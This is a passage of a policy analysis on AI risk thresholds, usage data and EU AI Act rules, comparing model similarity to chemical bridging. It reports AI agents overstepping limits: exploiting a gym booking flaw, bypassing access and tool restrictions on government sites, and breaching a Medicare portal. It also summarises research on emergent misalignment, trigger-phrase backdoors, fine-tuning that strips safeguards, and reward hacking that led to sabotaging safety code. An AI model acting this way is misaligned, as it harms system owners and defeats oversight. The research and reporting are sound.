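Engineers in other fields have worked with numerical risk limits for decades. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. They want similar figures for AI and calculate risk as a product:

Risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

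The first step is to estimate each factor for a world without AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, discusses the estimates with the others, and may revise them. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total risk.

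An advantage of a numerical estimate is that it can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, the model needs correcting, but a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. Murray and colleagues have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks. They don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market, so it could not provide estimates for every row of an aggregation table.

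In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used this kind of model to estimate how much cyber harm AI adds in a year. Their estimate for a publicly available AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview was about $67.9 billion. About 73% of that came from many low-value attacks, such as phishing. This share follows largely from how they divided up existing cybercrime, as they acknowledge, so it gives only limited support to the claim that small harms add up. They also scaled their results to an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the ends of that range, their total would be about $14 billion or $136 billion.

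Anterola and colleagues could not derive any threshold for biology. Cyber researchers can check their estimates against records of past attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have not observed how often they occur, how often they succeed or how much harm they would do.

### When nobody can measure the decisive number

Researchers have nevertheless estimated some biological risks. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk from lone attackers. If AI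 enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year.

These estimates differ by much less than the hundredfold changes in the example, although they concern somewhat different events. Medians also don't show how widely individual estimates vary. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers estimated the existential risk from AI, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. AI models asked the same question agreed much more closely, mostly giving figures between 3.5% and 15.8%. But models that learned from much the same text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The Forecasting Research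 Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of such risks.

One reply is that institutions already estimate the risk of events that have hardly ever happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and calls for the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This shows that a regulator can demand an estimate, but not that the estimate will be accurate. AI providers also have a reason to underestimate, since a low estimate may put them in a lower tier, whereas an insurer that sets its price too low may lose money.

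Evidence can also narrow the disagreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved notably closer together after they saw one another's forecasts and the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. Most slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak. Some of the convergence may have come from forecasters following the group, but the trial also gave them evidence to reason from.

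Severity-first screening is the more convincing reply because it does not require a precise figure. A regulator could leave dangerous biology out of the sum and use capability tests to decide whether the assistant needs the strictest safeguards. It would then add up the risks of the other uses, which come to 1,809 points in the example. Providers can check the probabilities for these uses against real cases, since an assistant with a billion sessions a year would harm about 80,000 people through health answers and 200,000 through rankings. However, this approach returns to the worst-case rule for the most severe harms.

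### Adding up deaths, money and rights

Even with perfect probabilities, adding up risks requires a common unit. Money is the usual choice, and courts sometimes put a price on a right. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data to another country. But it is much harder to defend putting a price on freedom of expression or the rule of law. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission said it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

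Even deaths and money are hard to compare. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That is equivalent to $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which would imply only $100,000 per death. California's legislators and Saeri and colleagues probably didn't mean their thresholds as exchange rates, but a regulator would get very different totals depending on which of the three sources they used to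 score severity.

An ordinal scale, which ranks harms without saying how far apart they are, avoids some of this. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that regulators could derive a ranking from court decisions, such as those that put data protection above a company's freedom to do business. Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a severity scale from 1 to 5, with separate descriptions for deaths, financial losses and intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before. The researchers caution that these are averages of opinion, and that the harms described at each level may not be equivalent. A lasting authoritarian regime, for instance, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

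An ordinal scale is enough for screening, because a regulator only needs to know which harms are above a line. But its levels can't be added together. Five harms at level 1 don't equal one at level 5, and if each level is ten times as bad as the one below, it would take 10,000. Anyone who wants a total has to decide how much worse each level is than the one below, which is the comparison the scale was supposed to avoid.

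### Choosing the method that lowers the tier

The more choices a method leaves open, the more room it gives for risk hacking. Two assessors can apply recognised statistical methods to the same data and get very different totals. Suppose the assistant has a billion sessions a year, 10,000 of them on dangerous biology, and three years pass without a catastrophe. A provider that counts only observed events enters a probability of zero, which gives a total of 1,809. A cautious regulator enters the highest probability still compatible with the record. At the usual 95% confidence level, that is about 3 divided by the 30,000 biology sessions, or one in 10,000, which gives a total of about 101,809.

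A provider could also lower its average risk by adding low-risk sessions. If the provider in the example attracted nine million more drafting sessions for each original million, its average would fall from 2,809 points per million sessions to about 290 without making anyone safer. A limit on total harm per year would prevent this, but it would push services into higher tiers simply for being popular.

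Existing rules leave much of this to the companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards allow verbal, semi-quantitative or quantitative measures of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's policy for giving little detail on how the company determines severity and probability, and recommends explicit estimates of both for each risk model.

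Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations of probability, so that a provider can't report only the most favorable one. In the example, the provider would have to publish both 1,809 and 101,809. That would show the uncertainty, but the regulator would still have to decide which figure determines the tier. It could use the higher figure by default and accept a lower one only with evidence, so that a provider would gain nothing by collecting less data.

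## Whether stated purposes match actual use

The companies behind the largest assistants collect data on how people use them and publish some of it. This data matters most for the intended-use rule, which protects people only if customers mostly keep to the uses the provider describes.

### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined messages sent to ChatGPT up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers drew 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. An AI model sorted each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

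| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% |
| – of which tutoring and teaching | 10.2% |
| Writing | 28.1% |
| – of which editing or criticising the user's own text | 10.6% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |

Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%.

Most of these messages would fit a provider's description of its assistant as a tool for writing, learning and everyday questions. But a single purpose listed in Annex III makes the whole system high-risk, so a regulator also needs to know about uses that make up only a small share of messages.

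Anthropic (2026), by contrast, classed only about 35% of weekday conversations with Claude as personal in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use the assistant. The two companies count different things, and Anthropic categorizes coursework separately, but the gap is still wide for two assistants whose providers could describe them in much the same words.

### Health, jobs and the law

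Health is the sensitive area with the best figures. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that health accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. About 200 million people, a quarter of the service's 800 million regular users, asked about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million asked every day.

Uses in employment and law are much harder to find in the data because none of the 24 topics is recruitment, credit or legal advice. If an employer pasted in forty CVs and asked for the best five, the message would probably count as writing or data analysis.

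Anthropic's June report classifies conversations by what Claude produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). Anthropic points out that the type of output doesn't identify the purpose. Of the conversations that produced a plan or strategy, 44% were for work and 49% were personal, and translations split almost as evenly.

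Even a precise topic may not show whether a use is high-risk, because the Act's categories depend on who is deciding about whom. Anthropic can tell that people use Claude for job applications, for example. An employer who uses it to rank cover letters is putting it to a high-risk use, but a job seeker who uses it to polish one is not. OpenAI counts between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, from people who want to compare plans or handle a claim, whereas Annex III covers insurers' use of AI to assess risks and set prices for health insurance. A regulator who classified messages by topic would count millions of harmless ones and might miss the few that are high-risk.

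The mix of uses also changes over time. At weekends the personal share of Claude conversations rises to just under 50%, with more medical questions and requests for investment advice. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Over longer periods the changes are larger. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing made up 53.7% of conversations in November 2023, but that users later turned increasingly to conversational and personal topics. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of new accounts and found that people had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months as in their first weeks. A description that fits how customers use a system when they sign up may fit less well months later.

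### What the figures leave out

The published samples contain the least data on the uses that the Act regulates most strictly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. It excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. A bank or large employer is likely to have a business account, so its lending and hiring decisions would not appear in the data.

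OpenAI's study of new accounts also excluded users under 18 and users the company had banned. There are good privacy reasons to exclude children, and banned accounts matter little to a study of ordinary adoption. But people who ask for help with weapons or fraud are among the most likely to be banned, so the sample can't show how often users make such requests.

Software that sorts conversations by use also makes mistakes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with Chatterji and colleagues' study, compared automatic labels with labels assigned by hand for conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the labels scored 0.82 on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, but only 0.55 on what the user wanted from it. When the software labelled a conversation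 as self-expression, it was right about 35% of the time.

Errors like these matter more for rare uses. Suppose that 1,000 of every million conversations involve ranking job applicants. Software that finds 900 of them, and wrongly flags just 1% of the rest, produces this count:

900 + (0.01 × 999,000) = 900 + 9,990 = 10,890

The reported share would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true share, and about 92% of the flagged conversations would have nothing to do with ranking applicants. A provider would quickly correct such an overestimate, but it has less reason to look for the 100 cases the software missed.

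Even a large sample can miss the rarest uses. If researchers searched 1.58 million random messages with perfect accuracy and found none about building a weapon, the true share could still be nearly two in a million, at 95% confidence. On a service with ten billion messages a week, that would be about 19,000 messages a week.

And no count of messages shows what happened next. A log records that an assistant suggested a dose, but not whether anyone took it.

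Outsiders can do little to check whether a system's actual use matches its stated purpose. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic says that a handful of companies hold most of the data on real use and often analyse it to answer their own questions. Public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. In an Anthropic pilot, three outside groups designed studies, the company collected the data, and the groups analysed the results independently. A regulator could use the same arrangement, but it would still depend on the company to collect the data.

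### Medical advice from products that are not medical devices

In health, researchers have also tested directly whether an assistant stays within its stated limits. In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions can count as a medical device and need authorisation from the FDA. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested two popular large language models when the FDA had authorised none for this purpose. They instructed the models to stay within the FDA's guidelines, then tried to get them to give decision support that only an authorised device may provide. The models readily gave it across a range of scenarios.

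The researchers tested whether they could induce such answers, so the study doesn't measure how often ordinary users get them. The models are also more than two years old, and newer ones may follow instructions better. Still, an instruction inside the product did not work in these tests, even though it is a stronger safeguard than a line in the terms of service.

*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that general-purpose models come with statements that people should not use them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them for decisions about health. Providers rely on these statements in their terms, and the statements have legal value to them. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* explains that an application can fall outside medical device regulation if its developer neither designed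 it for medical purposes nor intended it to replace clinical judgement.

OpenAI's healthcare report does not fit well with that position. It tells of a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost her vision. The daughter entered the symptoms, and ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke. Her mother checked her blood pressure, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. In this story, ChatGPT does what a diagnostic device does, and a European regulator could treat such stories as promotional evidence of a medical purpose.

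In the same report, OpenAI asks the FDA for clearer rules. It argues that because the agency evaluates devices disease by disease, it could demand data on every possible disease, which OpenAI calls neither feasible nor necessary. The company has a point about feasibility, but if nobody can test an assistant for every condition people ask about, that is a reason to doubt that any single statement of purpose describes the product.

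Declaring a medical purpose doesn't fully solve the problem either. When a provider adapts a general model to one medical task, EU medical device law expects it to define, estimate, reduce and monitor the risks of that task. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the model's remaining general abilities conflict with this approach.

### Agents that go beyond the task

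A chatbot's actual use differs from its stated purpose when customers use it for something else. An agent chooses many of its own steps, so it can also do something that neither the provider nor the customer had in mind.

*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, August 2026) describes an employee of an Australian AI company who asked OpenClaw, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which the user had not asked it to do.

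Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers similar behaviour inside the company. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases it bypassed a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal.

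*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Annex III does not list booking a gym class, and no provider would list breaking into a health portal as a purpose of its product. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A defender of the intended-use rule can correctly reply that Anthropic's cases arose in tests and internal work, not in a product that a customer had bought for a stated purpose. The gym case, however, arose in ordinary use. These cases alone don't establish how often such harm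 occurs, because that would require knowing how many tasks agents complete without incident.

The worst-case rule might not have done better, because company thresholds for cyberattacks concern severe or catastrophic harm, and jumping the queue at a gym falls well below that. The incidents have access in common, since each agent could act on somebody else's computer system. Anthropic's response fits this reading. The company cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

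Human supervision also varies by product, even when the purpose is similar. In Anthropic's June data, a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article in the ordinary Claude apps took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the typical session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so a risk tier based on purpose would treat both the same. Claude Code sessions more often run on the most capable models, but a gap in autonomy remained when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model.

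### Restrictions, monitoring and duties on deployers

Supporters of the intended-use rule expect providers to restrict uses and monitor for violations, not just document the intended use, and they expect the law to put duties on deployers.

Restrictions work best when a provider builds them into the product. If an assistant's terms exclude recruitment, the provider can train it to refuse to rank applicants, and a regulator can check this in an afternoon by submitting invented CVs. This approach works less well for health. Seven in ten of the American health conversations that OpenAI analysed took place outside normal clinic hours, and people more than half an hour's drive from a hospital sent over 580,000 health messages a week. An assistant that refused all health questions would comply with terms that exclude health, but it would leave many of these people worse off.

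Monitoring is more feasible than the Business Software Alliance suggests. Anthropic can report that recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, so it could presumably count how often people use its consumer app to rank job applicants. However, providers may be unable to see how people use downloaded models, or what business customers do under contracts that keep their data private. Monitoring agents may also reveal harm too late to prevent it, and the people affected may not hear about it until months later, as the Medicare case illustrates.

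Duties on deployers don't cover private use, which made up more than 70% of messages by the end of the period Chatterji and colleagues studied. The duties can also miss some use at work. OpenAI's data on individual accounts includes much professional use, and an employer may not know that a manager is comparing candidates on a personal subscription. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents and step in when necessary.

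So the reply is fairly convincing for a company that buys an assistant, knows how its staff use it and has lawyers to read the terms, but much less so for a patient using one at home at night or an AI agent that has found a flaw in a website.

### The data a regulator would need

A regulator who wanted to settle whether an exclusion works would need figures that the published studies don't provide:

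- counts of each use in Annex III, by what the output is for and whom it affects, instead of by topic
- coverage of business accounts, agents and banned users, with separate safeguards for data about children
- error rates for the sorting software, from hand-checked samples that include conversations it did not flag
- the share of excluded uses before and after the provider announced the exclusion
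- for agents, the number of tasks, the actions that affected outside systems, how many of those a person had approved, and how many went wrong
- follow-up on a sample of cases, to learn whether people acted on the output and whether it hurt anyone.

A company that already samples conversations every day should be able to do much of this, but the obstacle is partly legal. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and an assistant is not classed as high-risk if its provider excludes every high-risk use. The provider can therefore avoid the duty to collect data that might show the exclusion is failing. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, but recurring unfair rankings would probably not qualify.

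Such data would make the dispute over stated purposes easier to resolve. If the share of an assistant's use that involves ranking applicants fell to almost nothing after its provider excluded recruitment, the regulator could reasonably leave it in the low tier. If the share barely changed, there would be a much stronger case for treating recruitment as part of the assistant's purpose, as paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines does with broadly marketed systems. For agents, the regulator should compare how incident rates vary by task with how they vary by level of access. If an agent that books gym classes goes wrong about as often as one that files tax returns, but both go wrong far less often when a person has to approve each form, the tier should depend on the agent's level of access.

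## Whether a tested system can stand in for an untested one

Usage figures and capability tests describe one version of a system at one time. Providers may release a new version within weeks, sell several sizes of the same model, and let customers fine-tune copies. Nobody can assess all of these from scratch, so a regulator has to decide when one system's results can also be used for another. Chemical companies make the same decision when they use bridging to classify an untested mixture.

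### The six bridging principles

REACH Online's *Bridging principles for the classification of mixtures* reproduces the EU's version of the rules. A company may use them only if it has enough data on similar tested mixtures and on the hazardous ingredients. It applies them separately to each hazard class.

Under the dilution principle, a company that adds a diluent such as water to a tested mixture can keep the original classification if the diluent is no more hazardous than the least hazardous original ingredient and the company has no reason to expect it to change the hazards of the others. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on the Application of the CLP Criteria* (2017) notes that this may overstate the hazard, so a company can use the acute toxicity formula instead. For example, a mixture with an acute toxicity estimate of 40 mg/kg is in category 2. If the company adds an equal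 amount of water, bridging leaves the mixture in category 2, but the formula gives 80 mg/kg, which is category 3.

Batching lets a manufacturer test one batch of a paint stripper and apply the result to next month's batch. Both batches must be the same commercial product, made by the same supplier or under its control. If there is reason to believe the batches differ enough to change the classification, the manufacturer has to evaluate the new one.

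A mixture in the highest category stays there if the company raises the concentration of the ingredients in that category. For example, if a pesticide with 10% of a category 1 poison tests as category 1, the company can classify a version with 15% as category 1 without testing it.

Interpolation requires two tested mixtures with the same components and the same category. An untested third mixture belongs in that category too if its concentrations of the hazardous components lie between theirs. If cleaners with 10% and 20% of an irritant both test as skin irritants, one with 15% is classified as a skin irritant without a test.

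Under the principle of substantially similar mixtures, a company can swap one ingredient of a tested mixture and keep its classification. One mixture contains A and B, and the other contains C and B. The concentration of B must be essentially the same in both, and the concentration of C must equal that of A. A and C must be in the same hazard category, and neither may be expected to affect the hazard of B. In an ECHA example, a tested skin irritant is 10% A and 90% B. A mixture of 10% C and 90% B gets the same classification if C is also as potent as A.

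Aerosols are the remaining case. A cleaner in a spray can has the same classification as the liquid if the propellant doesn't affect its hazards during spraying and scientific evidence shows that the spray is no more hazardous than the liquid.

Some of these principles don't cover every hazard. According to Karjalainen, companies can't use interpolation or the rule on highly hazardous mixtures for cancer, genetic damage, harm to reproduction or allergies. The aerosol rule doesn't cover environmental hazards.

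The EU also sets numerical limits on how far a mixture's composition can change before a company must re-evaluate it. An ingredient that makes up 2.5% or less of the mixture may vary by 30% of its original concentration, so an ingredient at 2% can range from 1.4% to 2.6%. An ingredient that makes up more than 25% may vary by only 5%. This tolerance applies only to hazards for which the mixture is already classified. The company must re-evaluate the mixture for any other hazard after any change.

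### How inspectors judge similarity

Companies have an incentive to apply these principles too loosely, since a well-chosen comparison can produce a milder label. ECHA's *Guide for enforcement of mixture classification based on bridging principles* (2024) sets out what national inspectors should check. The reference mixture's classification must be based on adequate and reliable tests. The company may use only one principle for each hazard class, except with aerosols. It also can't combine several reference mixtures to cover all the ingredients of the untested one.

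Inspectors compare the identities of the ingredients as well as their hazard categories. For example, two surfactants, the substances that make detergents clean, can behave differently in a mixture, so a company can't treat them as interchangeable just because they share a category.

One of ECHA's two worked cases is an untested liquid laundry detergent. The company had classified it as an eye irritant based on four other detergents, although the calculation from its ingredients gave the more severe category of serious eye damage. None of the four had test data that could support the milder category on its own. The ingredients also did not match. Surfactants that can seriously damage the eye made up 37% of the untested detergent, and 34% and 35% of two of the others, but they were not the same surfactants. ECHA concluded that the company could not use bridging.

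The other case, a liquid cleaner, is more surprising because its reference mixture did have a valid test. The untested cleaner also contained less of the listed hazardous ingredients (6.7% in total, compared with 11.8%), but ECHA still rejected the comparison. The surfactant that the two products shared made up 0.5% of one and 1.9% of the other, and the untested cleaner contained another surfactant, absent from the reference, that can seriously damage the eye. The cleaner was also very acidic, and the inspectors had no test results showing that it was not corrosive.

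If a company can't show that an untested mixture is similar enough to a tested one, it must classify the untested mixture by calculation and can't use a milder result from the tested one. National authorities have also agreed that a company needs more confidence in its data when tests found the first mixture harmless, because a test may have missed the hazard and the ingredients of the untested mixture may interact in new ways.

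### The rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The closest AI equivalent is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which lets a provider do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for less work on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

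A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or its provider has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.
2. The provider making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models. For another company's model, the provider needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters.
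3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the harm could occur.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. These benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
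3. The provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or access to tools that could foreseeably increase the risk to a material extent, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

The provider has to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

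A model that qualifies does not need evaluations by independent outside experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its provider also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model reports.

The Code is more lenient than chemical law in two respects. First, ECHA accepts only reference mixtures with reliable test data, whereas an AI model can serve as a reference if it was already on the market in July 2025 and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. There may be no such grounds only because nobody looked closely. Second, the Code gives a lot of weight to overall test scores, and lower scores would count in a model's favour. ECHA, by contrast, rejected the liquid cleaner even though it contained less hazardous material than its reference.

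One defence of the Code is that AI models have no list of ingredients that inspectors could match one by one. Two models with the same architecture and nearly the same training data may differ in billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the models will behave. Test scores are the best evidence available, and the condition about known differences requires the provider to consider changes that the scores don't reflect. But the provider decides whether it has met that condition, and the condition covers only differences the provider knows about.

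### The one-third threshold

The Code's rule applies to providers. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use training compute as an indicative criterion. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

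If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A modifier who exceeds the threshold usually has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

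Reaching the one-third threshold takes a great deal of training. The 100-billion-parameter model used earlier as an example took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it is 4 × 10^24. At six operations per parameter per token, a modifier would have to train the model on about 6.7 trillion more tokens to reach it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be that large and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

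Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the threshold applies only to downstream companies. When the original provider develops the model further from the same large training run, the result always counts as the same model, even if the provider fine-tunes it for a specialised task. The provider still has to test it. Under the Code, providers of models with systemic risk carry out lighter evaluations at points they define in advance, for example after a certain amount of training or when they give the model new tools, and repeat the full assessment if certain conditions are met.

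Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the AI Act's requirements. Later changes can amount to a "substantial modification" if that assessment did not foresee them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a vendor that replaces the model inside its recruitment software with a newer one, significantly changing the software's accuracy. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the vendor wrote in the original assessment. A vendor can therefore reduce its later work by describing expected changes broadly in that assessment.

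Schnurr also observes that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, so there is no baseline for comparison. If a provider adds planning and tool use to a chat assistant, it may start to contribute to high-risk purposes that no one deployed it for. The assistant is then like a chemical mixture that has been changed and has no tested mixture to compare it with.

### Small amounts of training with large effects

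Small amounts of training can have large effects on behaviour, which makes the one-third threshold a less reliable guide to it. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that praised the enslavement of humans by AI. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

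If each example had 500 tokens, the same fine-tuning of the 100-billion-parameter model would take about 1.8 × 10^18 operations, roughly two million times fewer than the one-third threshold.

The control experiments matter even more for bridging. In one, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The resulting model showed almost no misalignment outside programming. A comparison of the two datasets by size and type of content would have found them substantially similar, because they had the same number of examples and differed only in a few words in the requests.

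Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the prompt contained the phrase, and less than 0.1% of the time when it didn't. An evaluator who didn't know the phrase would probably have found the model as safe as the original model.

Later work suggests that this effect also occurs in other models and with other datasets. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) describes smaller open models that were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. When *Nature* published the research by Betley and colleagues in January 2026, the highest rate they reported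 had risen to about 50%. The rates still vary a good deal, and the insecure code had a much weaker effect on an open model from Alibaba than on GPT-4o. Most of these experiments also used data that an ordinary business would have no reason to choose.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken a model's safeguards, though usually less than harmful data does. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, was enough to remove most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Common, harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, but to a lesser extent. OpenAI's models have changed considerably since then, so the exact figures no longer apply, but a customer who fine-tunes a model for customer service can't assume that its safeguards still work as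 they did when the provider tested them.

Training by the provider itself can have similar effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and when asked to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but some of the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. This is a problem for the Code's rule on similar models, because the model could score the same as a safe one on a light-weight benchmark based on chats.

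Further training can also improve a model's behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a misaligned model. This is encouraging for repairs, but it also means that a test result may be a poor guide to a model once somebody has trained it further, even briefly.

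These findings don't make the one-third threshold unreasonable for deciding who has a provider's duties, which is what the Commission uses it for. A lower threshold would impose those duties on thousands of small companies that fine-tune a model for invoices or product descriptions. For models with systemic risk, the Code also requires the original provider to test its safeguards against fine-tuning attacks if its safety case depends on those safeguards. The threshold is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that a model modified with less compute still behaves like the original.

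### Gains without retraining

A model can also become more capable without any change to its parameters, for example when it is given better tools. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 2,294 real problems from software projects. When the model received relevant files and had to answer directly, it solved 1.3% of them. With an interface that let it search, edit and run code, it solved 12.5%. Current models do far better on such tasks, but the comparison is useful because the model was the same in both cases.

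Repeated attempts can help as much. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let an open model try a smaller set of similar problems many times. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the automatic checks, so the 56% figure applies best to tasks where a user can easily recognise a correct answer. Breaking into a computer is often such a task, but growing a virus is not, because each attempt may take weeks.

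The effect of longer reasoning depends on the task. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues made a model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems.

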